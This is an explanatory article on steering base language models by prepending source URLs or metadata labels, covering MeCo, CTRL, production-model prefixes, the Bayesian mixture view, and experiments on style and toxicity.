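# Steering a language model by putting a chosen source URL before the prompt

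## What it means to steer a model with a source URL

Steering a language model with a source URL means putting a web address before the prompt so that the model continues the prompt roughly as a page from that site would. The technique applies mainly to models whose training text included such addresses.

Imagine giving one such model the opening "Tim Cook is" three times. The first time, nothing stands before it. The second time, the line "URL: en.wikipedia.org" stands above it with an empty line between, and the third time the address is boards.4chan.org, an anonymous image board with a name for offensive posts. Without an address, the model has to spread its bets over everything the web holds about the long-time head of Apple. Under the Wikipedia address a sober biographical sentence becomes more likely, and under the 4chan address a jeer does. (More likely, not certain. A program draws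 the words at random from the model's probabilities, and the address only shifts those probabilities.)

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses Tim Cook as an example to show why a source URL might help. His name appears online in memes, biographies, interviews and financial reports, and ordinary training treats all of these alike.

### Tokens, prediction and base models

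A language model works on tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list, often a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. The prompt is the sequence the user supplies at the start.

The model learns these probabilities in training, and the first and longest stage of training is pretraining. A training program feeds the model a very large body of text and checks, at each position, what probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into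 output, to lower the loss.

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, and all it does is continue text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists. The chat assistants most people know have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a base model on examples of requests and good responses.

What a base model writes therefore depends on what kind of text the prompt looks like, and the training text varies widely. In DCLM, the filtered collection of web pages that Gao and colleagues used most, the largest source is the English Wikipedia, with about one document in 390. Next come Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and the *Guardian* newspaper, followed closely by Urban Dictionary and a fan-fiction archive. Ordinary pretraining doesn't label documents with their source,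 so the model can infer it only from the words, and a document's first sentence is often poor evidence of where it came from.

### The training recipe

Metadata conditioning means putting information about a document, such as its URL, in front of the document's text during pretraining. Gao and colleagues at Princeton University presented a recipe for this called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They tested it on models with 600 million to 8 billion weights. Most of the steering results come from a model with 1.6 billion weights trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM text, which took about two days on 32 graphics processors.

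Source URLs are easy to collect because most web corpora derive from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and many of them keep each page's URL. Gao and colleagues kept only the domain, so the URL of Wikipedia's article on Bill Gates becomes en.wikipedia.org. *Beyond URLs* (2025), a later study of metadata in pretraining, suggests that the domain is usually associated with a text's format and quality, while the rest of the URL is usually associated with its topic. A model trained with domains alone should therefore learn more about how a site's pages are written than about what a single page covers.

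For the first 90% of training, every document follows one template. It opens with "URL: en.wikipedia.org" (or whatever the domain is), then come two line breaks, then the text. The model has the whole of this as input, but the loss covers the document's tokens only. If c stands for the address line and x₁, x₂, … for the tokens of the document, the training program minimises

−Σ log P(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

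where the sum runs over the positions t in the document. The vertical bar means "given": the address counts as known at every step, and the model never has to guess it. Gao and colleagues left the address out of the loss because, in preliminary trials, including it slightly hurt the model's later test results. So the model gets no practice at predicting which label comes next. It gets a great deal of practice at predicting text under a label.

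For efficiency, Gao and colleagues packed several documents into each 8,192-token training sequence. They blocked the model from drawing on one document while predicting another, so each URL affects only the predictions for the document it precedes.

The last 10% of training is the cooldown, which uses documents without source URLs. It continues the same run, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, keeps falling on the same schedule. In the DCLM experiments, the cooldown documents were also ones the model had not seen earlier in training.

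Leaving out the cooldown shows why it is used. Gao and colleagues trained four models, each with 1.6 billion weights, that differed only in how their training data combined labelled and plain text. They tested all four without a URL on ten sets of questions about science, common sense and general knowledge, with five worked examples before each question. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the ten sets, along with the percentages for three individual sets.

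| Training text | Average of ten | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain throughout (standard model) | 55.7 | 42.7 | 64.8 | 35.2 |
| With URL throughout | 50.3 | 28.8 | 37.2 | 41.0 |
| 90% with URL, 10% plain, mixed together | 56.4 | 43.1 | 63.7 | 39.9 |
| 90% with URL, then 10% plain (MeCo) | 56.7 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 38.5 |

When prompted without a URL, the model trained only on text with a URL in front scored 5.4 points lower than the standard model. That is what one would expect if it had come to rely on the URL, since it had never seen text without one in training. Most of the drop came from two test sets, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA, where the score fell by 27.6 points. The same model scored highest on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, but a high score there is no sign of a better-trained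 model. The standard model's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 early in training to 35.2 at the end, while nearly everything else about it improved.

Training on a small amount of plain text more than repairs the damage, but it is less clear whether that text has to come at the end. MeCo beat the mixed run by only 0.3 points, and Gao and colleagues trained each model once. To gauge the role of chance, they took the standard model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different text, which gave averages of 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. But that check varies only the last tenth of training, and two complete runs from different starting points might well differ more. Such variation could explain the 0.3-point edge, but the 5.4-point drop is far too large for that. The length of the cooldown seems to matter fairly little. Doubling it to 20% gave an average of 56.8, and the average slipped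 only at 30%, to 56.2.

The paper's main result is about training efficiency, and steering was a secondary aim. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the score of 56.7 that a model trained with metadata conditioning reached on 160 billion. With equal training data, the conditioned model led at all four sizes, by 0.2 points at 600 million weights, 1.0 at 1.6 billion, and 0.6 at both 3 and 8 billion. No test prompt in those comparisons contained a URL, so the results are evidence that training with URLs is more efficient, but not that users can steer the model with a URL afterwards.

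### What happens when a user supplies the address

Conditional inference means running a trained model with a chosen URL, or other metadata, in front of the prompt. This changes the input but not the weights, so the effect lasts only while the added text stays in the input. Further training, by comparison, alters the weights for every later use. The only extra computation conditional inference needs is for processing the few added tokens.

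To the model, "en.wikipedia.org" is a handful of tokens; it does not visit the site or look anything up there. The address affects the output only through the statistical associations that training built between those tokens and the text that followed them. If a site changed its character after the crawl, the model would still write in the old one. The address also need not exist. Gao and colleagues made up www.factquizmaster.com for a set of elementary science questions because its words suggest the right sort of page. It is hard to say how well an invented address can work, because the model has no documents from that site and can rely only on the meaning of the parts of its name.

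The association seems to survive the cooldown, the last tenth of training, when the model saw no URLs. Gao and colleagues ran their steering tests on models that had been through the cooldown, and URLs chosen to suit each question set still raised the ten-task average from 56.7 to 57.2.

A user can also put the same line above a prompt for a standard model. Web pages contain many addresses, so a standard model has learned something about what sort of text goes with Wikipedia's. This is plain prompting, as is asking in ordinary words for a given source or style. Plain prompting is the obvious baseline for conditional inference because it needs no special training. Training on labels in order to steer by them is older than MeCo. CTRL, a model that Keskar and colleagues built in 2019, included source domains among its "control codes".

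### Metadata prefixes in production models

Gao and colleagues used research models that were small even for 2025. Developers have since used similar prefixes to train much larger models. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model of the same name from the Chinese company StepFun. The model has 196 billion weights, of which 11 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 17.2 trillion tokens of text. StepFun put a readable line of metadata before each training example, giving its content type (such as code, book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. The report gives no sample values for domain or source, so it is hard to tell whether "source" is ever as specific as a web address.

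StepFun treated the loss on this line in two ways, one after the other. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens the loss covered the metadata as well as the text. With M for the metadata and x for the text, the model was learning to predict the pair, and the loss on a pair splits into two parts:

−log P(M, x) = −log P(M) − log P(x | M).

The first part is the loss on the label, and the second is the loss on the text given the label. After 3.8 trillion tokens, a little over a fifth of the total, StepFun dropped the first part and kept the label in the input, which made the objective the same as MeCo's. It did so on the hypothesis that the model should have learned to use the metadata by then, so the rest of training could focus on predicting the text. StepFun's early use of a label loss is somewhat at odds with a preliminary finding at Princeton that such a loss does slight harm, but the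 two are hard to compare because they differ in scale and StepFun stopped the practice early. A model trained to predict labels might also be able to write its own when the user leaves one out.

StepFun's motive, again, was efficient training. The appendix that describes the prefix doesn't compare the model with one trained without it, and it reports no test of steering. The case shows that a developer thought labels were worth including in a run of this size, but not whether a user could benefit from them in the finished model, after all its later training.

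*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses a loosely related method. It is an open recipe for midtraining, the stage between pretraining and the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or agent. Its code data consists of whole repositories. Each file opens with a header that gives the repository name and file path, and the loss skips the header, as in MeCo. A file path hints at the contents of a file much as a URL hints at the contents of a web page. For example, "tests" or "docs" in the path is a strong hint about what follows. But these headers sit inside one long sequence, where neighbouring files import one another, so besides giving the origin of the text, they help the model tell the files apart.

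### What people try to steer

Researchers who experiment with source URLs try to change four properties of the output. The first is toxicity, such as insults, obscenity and threats, which they usually measure by running a classifier over a large sample of generated text. The second is factual accuracy, usually measured as the share of benchmark questions the model gets right. The third is style, which includes the tone, vocabulary and register that distinguish an encyclopedia entry from a forum post on the same subject. The fourth is task format, which is whether the model follows a question with a short answer, a lettered choice, an essay or another question.

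It is hard to change one property of a model's output with a source URL without changing others. The addresses that Gao and colleagues invented for their question sets include www.testprepportal.com, www.wikihowquiz.com and www.socialskillsassessment.com, all of which suggest a test as well as a subject. If accuracy rises under such an address, the model may be drawing on better information, or it may only be giving a higher probability to a correct answer coming next, as it would on a quiz site. Using Wikipedia's address to reduce toxicity raises the same problem. An encyclopedia contains few insults, but it also contains little dialogue and almost no first person or jokes, so a user who wants a friendly forum reply without the abuse cannot use en.wikipedia.org to remove only the abuse.

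## Theory: why an address at the front changes what follows

An address narrows down the kinds of page that a prompt might come from. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, put this into a formula before presenting their own steering method, which uses a separate control signal. They imagine training text from just two sources, Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit. A model without a label has to cover both, and its best prediction is a weighted average:

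P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, source) × P(source | text),

where the sum runs over the sources. The first factor is how likely the token would be if the text came from that source. The second is how likely that source is, given the text so far. The usual name for it is the model's belief about the source, though the formula doesn't require the network to store such a number anywhere. An address acts mainly on the belief. If it settles the source completely, the sum shrinks to the single term P(next token | text, source).

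### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the only two sources are an encyclopedia and a forum, and the next word is an insult with probability 0.001 in the encyclopedia and 0.05 in the forum. If the opening words fit both equally well, and both are equally common, the belief in "forum" is 0.5. The probability of an insult is then

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0255.

With the encyclopedia's address in front, a model that reads it as ordinary text has some evidence about the source but no proof, since forum posts often link to encyclopedias. If the probability it assigns to the forum falls to 0.1, the probability of an insult drops to 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0059, most of which still comes from the forum. If the model instead treats the address as proof that the source is the encyclopedia, the probability of an insult is 0.001.

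The difference between evidence and proof matters more when other text follows the address. Suppose the prompt continues with five forum-like sentences, each three times as likely in the forum as in the encyclopedia. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds of "forum" by three. A belief of 0.1 that the source is the forum means odds of 1 to 9, and five sentences multiply those odds by 3⁵ = 243, which gives 27 to 1, or a belief of about 0.96. The probability of an insult rises back to about 0.048, almost the forum's own rate. Two such sentences would be enough to cancel the address's effect, because they bring the odds back to even. If the source is fixed, later text can't change the belief, and the probability of an insult stays at 0.001.

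Castillo and colleagues describe the slide in the first case as falling into a "Reddit mode". They say the belief belongs to whoever writes the text, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model when someone else writes part of the prompt.

The fixed case is too simple, though, because it holds the first factor constant when that factor also depends on the text. Wikipedia has articles about internet slang, and some of its pages quote abusive letters. An insult is surely more likely on a Wikipedia page that opens with five forum-like sentences than on an average one. So even a model for which the address settles the source should give an insult a probability above 0.001, because its prediction still depends on the text.

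### Do trained networks behave like the formula?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula to explain why a few worked examples in a prompt help a model with a task. The paper treats the examples as evidence about a hidden "concept" behind the document, such as the pattern of short biographies, in which a nationality follows a name. It proves that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, if the concepts are distinct enough and the model fits its training text exactly. The repeated multiplication by three above is a small case of this.

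Real networks fit their training text only roughly. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured the error using artificial sequences for which they could compute the ideal weighted average. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three families of random processes, and the transformer was given no label for the family. After four tokens, the predictions from two training runs of a four-layer network had losses only 0.005 and 0.003 bits above the ideal.

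In another experiment the process generating the tokens changed after 256 tokens, although the network had trained only on sequences in which it never changed. An ideal predictor with that training keeps counting evidence from before the change, so it adapts slowly. The network adapted about as slowly. After another 768 tokens, the change was still adding 0.350 bits per token to its loss, close to the predicted 0.345. If language models are similar, a long passage in one style should keep affecting the output well after the style has changed.

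These networks had at most 26 million weights and an alphabet of 64 symbols, so applying the results to web text is a large extrapolation. Feder and Urbanke also point out that a matching loss doesn't prove the network computes beliefs internally. The formula may describe the network's predictions well but be wrong about how the network makes them.

### What a standard model does with an address

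Since web pages contain URLs, a standard model should respond to an address too, but more weakly. An address in ordinary web text usually points to another page and rarely names the source of the page it appears on.

Both expectations hold in the tests by Gao and colleagues. Wikipedia's address made their standard model's output less toxic and had a larger effect on the conditioned model. Their invented quiz addresses raised the conditioned model's average score by 0.5 points and the standard model's by only 0.1.

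Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, separated the effect of training from the effect of the label itself. They trained pairs of models on the same news articles. One model in each pair saw the URL, country and continent before every article, and the other saw only the article. They then tested the models on 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency releases the census numbers. They asked each question under the labels of two different countries and counted how often the model's scores shifted towards the right answer both times. With 3 billion weights, this happened for 24.1% of the questions with the model trained on labelled articles and 21.4% with the other model. With 1 billion weights, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

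So most of the response needed no special training, and model size mattered far more than the labels in the training text. This result is less favorable to metadata conditioning than those of Gao and colleagues, but the labels were also easier because they named the country in plain words, which any model can learn to interpret from ordinary articles. A bare domain name gives a standard model much less information.

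Training can also give a label an effect that doesn't come from its wording. *Conditional Language Learning with Context* (2024) describes experiments in which a model with 7 billion weights was trained further on specialised text, with the same string before every passage. In one experiment the string announced an excerpt from a medical textbook, and in another it was a random identifier of digits and letters. Further training without a string made the model worse at predicting general web text, but training with either string hardly did. The paper's explanation is that the model learned which topic to expect after the string, without changing its expectations for other text. In terms of the formula, training tied a belief about the topic to a label, even one that had meant nothing before.

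### What training leaves open

A standard model treats the address as evidence of the source, but metadata conditioning doesn't guarantee that a conditioned model will treat it as conclusive. During this training, Wikipedia's address always appears above text from Wikipedia. On a real Wikipedia page, a model that treats the address as conclusive makes almost the same predictions as one that treats it as strong evidence that enough contrary text could outweigh. The two models therefore have almost the same loss, and training does little to favour either. Their predictions differ substantially only when the address and the text conflict, and the training documents contain no such conflicts.

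Castillo and colleagues prove that the loss is at its minimum when the model predicts correctly for every pairing of text and signal that occurs in training, whatever it predicts for other pairings. What a conditioned model does with Wikipedia's address above a forum thread therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise, and only a test can show that.

The same proof shows how much a model gains from using the signal. The gain equals the information that the signal carries about the coming text beyond what the earlier text already reveals. For a URL, this gain is small. About one DCLM document in 390 comes from the English Wikipedia, so an ideal predictor without labels gives Wikipedia a weight of 1/390 at the start. It therefore gives any Wikipedia article at least 1/390 of the probability that an ideal predictor with labels would. Since the natural logarithm of 390 is about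 6, knowing the address can lower the ideal predictor's loss by at most about 6 over the whole article, or 0.006 per token for a thousand-token article.

Most of that gain should come early, before the text itself reveals its source. Rarer domains allow a larger gain, and a real network may gain more than an ideal one because it is worse at inferring the source. Training therefore does little to make the model keep using the address deep into a document. As a result, a URL may steer the first sentences of an output more firmly than the later ones, and may work less well above a long prompt. Castillo and colleagues tried to counter the same weakness by splicing pieces of different documents together in training, so that the earlier text was less useful for predicting what followed and the control signal helped more.

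### Grammars with known labels

Nobody knows every source of real web text or exactly how each one generates its pages. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* by creating their own sources, in the form of artificial grammars. A sequence starts as a single symbol and grows in five steps. At each step, a program replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, following one of two sets of rules for that step. It picks one set per step at random for each sequence, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The metadata is the list of choices, five binary digits that identify the grammar completely.

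Higuchi and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers that differed only in how many of the digits they were given: none, the first one, the first three, or all five. The conditioned models received their digits in half of the training sequences and blanks in the other half, so they were also trained to work without metadata. The loss covered only the sequence itself, as in the URL recipe.

The conditioned models predicted the next token much better when the digits were present at test time than when they were absent. Without the digits, they performed the same as the standard model, and all four models had a loss of 0.748 at position 50 in the sequence.

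Despite the equal average, the models differed in what they could infer. Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the digits from each model's internal activations, using test sequences without metadata. With a five-token prompt, the classifiers did little better than chance on the models trained with three or five digits, but clearly better on the standard model. With 50 or 100 tokens, the gap had largely closed.

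They then gave each model the beginning of a sequence, again without metadata, and checked whether its completion obeyed one of the grammars. The table shows the percentage of completions that did.

| Digits shown in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| First one | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| First three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
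| All five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with their own version of the mixture formula. Write x for the prompt, y for the continuation and j for the digits. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, j) × P(j | x),

with the sum over all possible values of j. A model that often receives j in training becomes good at the first factor, continuing a text of known origin. It gets less practice at the second, working out the origin from the text. With a long prompt the second task is easy, and the better first factor can show through. With a short prompt the model fails at the second task, and the first is then of little use.

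The harm at five tokens is clear, but the benefit for long prompts is smaller and less regular. Models given one or three digits beat the standard model by two to seven points at 25 and 50 tokens, while the model given all five was about level with it. The zeros are odd because the four models had practically the same loss at position 5. A model that never completes a five-token prompt correctly must assign the correct completions very little probability, which should raise its loss. Perhaps the test always took the single likeliest token, so a slight difference in the probabilities could make every completion wrong. In that case, the models had worsened less than the table suggests.

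The results suggest that a conditioned model needs its label most when the user is steering it with a short prompt, such as "Tim Cook is", because the model is bad at inferring the information the label supplies. If the user leaves the label out, the same training may make the model perform worse. The 5.4-point drop of the model trained with URLs throughout is an extreme case. The cooldown gives the model practice at the second factor, inferring that information without the label. But including plain text in training is not always enough, since the grammar models had such practice in half of their training and still failed on short prompts.

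The pattern is milder in real text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion weights on educational web pages and tested them on nine sets of questions without giving a URL. With five worked examples before each question, the model trained with URLs averaged 47.8% and the standard model 46.7%. Without the examples, which made the prompt much shorter, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. The advantage almost disappeared, as would be expected from the grammar experiments, but the model trained with URLs did not score lower than the standard one.

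For real text, *Beyond URLs* reports that putting metadata before training documents made a text's topic easier to read from the model's activations, whereas in the grammar models the digits became harder to read. One likely reason is that a few real words reveal far more about a page than five abstract symbols reveal about a grammar. A question about photosynthesis already narrows down its likely sources before any address is added, so a model's weakness at guessing the source from little evidence will seldom matter.

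## Text sampled under a URL: style, topic and toxicity

The most direct way to see how a URL affects a model is to have the model generate text under it and read the result. Keskar, McCann and colleagues did this in *CTRL* (2019), six years before the MeCo paper. Their model, also called CTRL, had 1.63 billion weights, more than any other publicly available language model at the time. They trained it at Salesforce on 140 gigabytes of text. Every training sequence began with a "control code" that named its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Reddit posts had codes for individual forums, such as Legal or Diet. The training had no cooldown, so CTRL always needs a code.

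In two examples, changing the code changed both the subject and the tone of the text that followed the same opening words. After "A knife", the code Horror produced text about a scream and a weeping spider, while Reviews produced text from a satisfied customer. After "My neighbor is", Relationships produced a complaint about a jerk, and Legal produced text about a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool.

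### CTRL and its invented addresses

CTRL's training text also included OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Each page was preceded by the code Links and its full URL. A full URL often contains a date, a section name and a few words of the headline, so it gives the model much more information than a domain does. Keskar and colleagues then made up URLs in the same pattern and sampled text from the model under them.

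| Invented address | What CTRL wrote under it |
|---|---|
| cnn.com/2007/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | George W. Bush meets Tony Blair in London |
| cnn.com/2014/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | Barack Obama meets David Cameron |
| cnn.com/2018/09/20/us-president-meets-british-pm | Donald Trump and Theresa May meet for the first time |
| cnn.com/09/20/2018/star-spotted | Astronomers discover a rare event in the sky |
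| etonline.com/09/20/2018/star-spotted | Winona Ryder is out with friends in Manhattan |
| cnn.com/style/09/20/2018/george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on his acting career |
| cnn.com/politics/09/20/2018/george-clooney-interview | George Clooney on the Trump administration |

The first three addresses name two offices but not the politicians who hold them, and the year determines which politicians appear in the text. The word "star" refers to an astronomical object under the CNN address and to an actress under the *Entertainment Tonight* address. Changing the section name changes the topic of the Clooney interview from film to politics. The layout also changes with the date. The 2007 text opens with the dateline "LONDON, England (CNN)", while the 2014 and 2018 texts open with stray labels from a video player. An invented address doesn't have to match the site's usual pattern exactly,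 since three of the CNN addresses put the month before the year, which is not CNN's usual order.

The URL gave the text a genre and an approximate period, but the facts are less reliable. By September 2007 Blair had been out of office for almost three months, and Trump and May had first met in January 2017.

It is also hard to tell how much of the effect came from training with URLs. The words "us-president-meets-british-pm" are almost a headline, and any base model will tend to write a matching story under a headline. Measuring what the training added would require giving the same URLs to a model trained on the same pages without their URLs. The MeCo recipe normally keeps only the domain, so a user of a model trained this way can choose a site but has little reason to expect the rest of the URL to control the subject or date.

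Hand-picked samples can show that an effect exists, but not how often it occurs. Seven texts are very unlikely to match their URLs in people, subject and layout by accident. But if a model followed the URL only one time in ten, a researcher who drew twenty texts would still have an 88% chance of finding at least one good example. Even without any selection, seven successes out of seven would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 65%.

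CTRL's sampling method makes this harder to judge. Keskar and colleagues recommend almost always choosing the most probable next token, with a penalty for repetition. Text generated this way shows a highly probable continuation for a given URL but not the rest of the distribution.

A rate requires many random samples and some way to score them. For style, CTRL itself could supply a score. Keskar and colleagues used Bayes' rule to rank the possible sources of a given text:

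P(source | text) ∝ P(text | source) × P(source),

where ∝ means "proportional to", and they gave every source the same prior probability. One could draw a thousand texts under an address and count how many the model traces back to it. The ranking is fragile, however. For the sentence "Global warming is a lie", the forum r/unpopularopinion came third without a full stop and first with one. There is also something circular about letting a model grade its own imitation.

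### The MeCo toxicity experiment

Gao and colleagues measured toxicity on a larger scale. They sampled from a standard model and a conditioned model, using two different inputs for each. One input was only the start token, which opens every training document, so the model writes the beginning of some web page. The other was en.wikipedia.org. They drew 4,096 texts per condition, each between 10 and 128 tokens long.

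The text was sampled with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. A temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. For example, if a harmless word has a probability of 50% and an insult 2%, a temperature of 0.7 increases the ratio between them from 25 to 1 to about 99 to 1. Top-p then keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach 90% of the total probability, which often excludes the insult.

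These are ordinary settings, but they affect the size of the result. If a URL makes an insult three times less likely relative to a harmless word, the temperature alone makes it nearly five times less likely when text is sampled. The URL can therefore have a larger effect on the sampled text than on the model's own probabilities.

Gao and colleagues scored the texts with Detoxify, a program that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1 and separately scores categories such as insults and obscenity. They used its "unbiased" version, which its developers trained on nearly two million human-labeled comments, a dataset meant for studying unintended bias in such classifiers. They then averaged the scores over all the texts in each condition.

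The Wikipedia URL lowered average toxicity in both models, and more so in the conditioned model. Gao and colleagues describe the drop as "several-fold" compared with standard unconditional inference. If "standard" refers to the standard model, this comparison changes both the training and the input, so the URL accounts for only part of the drop.

The averages are small enough that Gao and colleagues plot them in thousandths, so they can depend on a handful of texts. If an average were 0.004, for example, the 4,096 scores would add up to about 16, which could mean sixteen openly abusive texts and thousands of harmless ones. A fall to 0.001 would then leave four abusive texts. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as sixteen to four only about 1% of the time, so a several-fold drop is probably real even with such small counts. A difference between four and two would mean very little.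 With this design, it is therefore easier to establish that the URL works on both models than that it works better on one of them, particularly as each model comes from a single training run.

The set-up also makes it easier for the URL to influence the text. There is no prompt to contradict the URL, and the texts are at most 128 tokens long, so the model has little chance to drift. If a URL's influence fades over a long document, as the theory suggests it may, this experiment would not detect it.

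### Less abuse or different subjects?

If a model reproduced the mixture of sources in DCLM exactly, only about ten of its 4,096 unprompted texts would be Wikipedia articles. The rest would resemble other web pages, and DCLM's fifty largest sources include the parents' forum Mumsnet and Nifty, an archive of erotic stories. Given Wikipedia's URL, a model that follows it well almost always writes encyclopedia articles. These are often about subjects that give little reason for abusive language, such as villages, beetles or football seasons.

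The average toxicity under an address is a weighted sum over topics:

average toxicity = Σ P(topic | address) × (average toxicity of texts on that topic under that address).

A URL can lower the overall toxicity of the sampled text by making hostile topics rarer or by making the model write about the same topics more politely.

A change in topics alone could lower the average toxicity score several-fold, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40% of the unprompted texts are about personal quarrels and have an average score of 0.010, while the rest have an average of 0.001. The overall average is 0.0046. If adding the URL cuts the share of quarrels to 5% but leaves the average for each group unchanged, the overall average falls to 0.00145, less than a third of what it was.

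Both explanations predict the larger drop in the conditioned model, so the drop doesn't show which one is right. Training with URLs should make the model better at imitating both Wikipedia's choice of subjects and its tone.

The distinction matters when the user has already chosen the subject, as in nearly all practical uses of a language model, because the prompt then fixes most of the first factor and only the second can still help. It makes no difference for some other uses, such as generating a large batch of inoffensive encyclopedic text.

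Gao and colleagues also used no prompts that invited abuse, so the results don't show whether the URL reduces toxicity when the prompt contains an insult. Their toxicity test used a single reputable site. They tried boards.4chan.org on question benchmarks but not in this test. Higher toxicity under that URL would have been good evidence that toxicity follows the character of the source.

The score also came from a single automatic classifier trained on comments. Such classifiers tend to give higher scores to text that mentions certain minorities and to text in African-American English, even when it is harmless. Formal prose may get a lower score than it deserves, because an encyclopedia-style article can argue that a group of people is inferior without using a rude word. If the URL makes the model's prose more formal, part of the drop could reflect how the classifier scores formal prose.

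### Separating manner from topic

A better experiment would hold the subject constant. Researchers could write several hundred neutral opening sentences on subjects that make people angry and come up in both encyclopedias and forums, such as a divorce, a football transfer or a minister's resignation. Their style would have to be neutral too, because a chatty opening is itself evidence that the text comes from a forum.

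Both models would then continue every opening under each of these conditions:

- no address;
- en.wikipedia.org;
- www.theguardian.com, which is reputable but full of opinion;
- boards.4chan.org;
- a meaningless string in place of the domain, to check whether the mere presence of a URL line has an effect.

Detoxify would score only the continuations, and the researchers would compare scores for continuations of the same opening. If Wikipedia's URL still lowered toxicity by a similar factor, most of the original drop would come from style, but if the effect nearly vanished, most of the drop would come from topic. Human readers would need to check some of the texts for hostility the classifier missed and for continuations that went off topic. A second set of hostile openings would test whether the URL still lowers toxicity when the text it precedes is hostile.

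Gao and colleagues trained one variant of their model on full URLs, which include a path as well as a domain. Reusing a path with different domains may not keep the subject constant, because the meaning of a path depends on the domain. The two "star-spotted" addresses in CTRL's table have the same path, but one led to text about an astronomical discovery and the other to text about an actress. A shared opening sentence is therefore a safer way to control for subject.

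Another option, which requires no new texts, is to sort the existing ones by topic, calculate the toxicity of each topic under each condition, and average the results using the same topic weights for every condition. However, Wikipedia's URL probably yields very few texts on the topics where most of the abuse occurs, so the toxicity estimates for those topics, which matter most, would be based on very few examples.

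### Labels that state the quality directly

A user who gives a source URL asks for clean text indirectly, by naming a site where text is usually clean. A label can also state the desired property directly. In CTRL, for example, a star rating could follow the code Reviews. With a rating of 5.0, the model wrote a review praising a hair product, and with 1.0, it wrote one complaining about a flimsy phone case.

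Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used this approach to reduce toxicity, leaks of personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. A scoring function rates each segment of the training text, usually a sentence or a line of code. Segments that score at or above a threshold get a "good" marker in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" marker. After training, the user puts the "good" marker at the start of the input. The researchers found that this cut the rate of unwanted content by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts chosen to provoke it.

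Gao and colleagues took their sampling settings and classifier from this work, but the two papers used different models and training text, so comparing "up to tenfold" with "several-fold" doesn't establish which label works better. The markers also had an advantage in the toxicity test, because they had been placed according to a toxicity classifier's scores, while Wikipedia's pages had not been selected for low Detoxify scores. A model trained on text labelled by a classifier should do well when a classifier scores its output.

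The more important difference concerns what else changes. Take a corpus that is half forum and half encyclopedia, and suppose that 5% of the forum's sentences are abusive and 0.1% of the encyclopedia's. With a perfect classifier, "good" sentences make up 95% of the forum and 99.9% of the encyclopedia. By Bayes' rule, the forum's share of all "good" sentences is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.487.

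So the marker removes the abuse but barely changes the mixture of sources, which becomes 48.7% forum text instead of 50%. Wikipedia's URL would remove the forum text too. The mixture barely changes only because abuse is rare, and the marker would shift it much more if most of the forum's sentences were abusive.

A model trained on text with "good" and "bad" markers inside it may generate markers itself, and a "bad" marker halfway through could lead to abusive text. A URL at the front of the text doesn't cause this problem. In the toxicity tests, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both markers to zero during sampling. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model generate "good" before each new line, and deleted the markers afterwards.

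They also found some loss of general ability, which they measured by how well the model predicted text from GPT-3, a much larger language model. They suspected that the missing markers caused the loss, since the model had seen hardly any text without them. MeCo's cooldown addresses the same kind of problem. A stricter threshold makes the output cleaner but reduces ability somewhat, because it leaves fewer "good" segments to learn from.

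*Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al., 2025) uses a different arrangement, tagging only unsafe text. The tag appears at random positions within an unsafe passage, about 50 times per 1,000 tokens (5%). At inference, the user doesn't supply the tag. Instead, the program that generates the text checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next and uses it as a warning.

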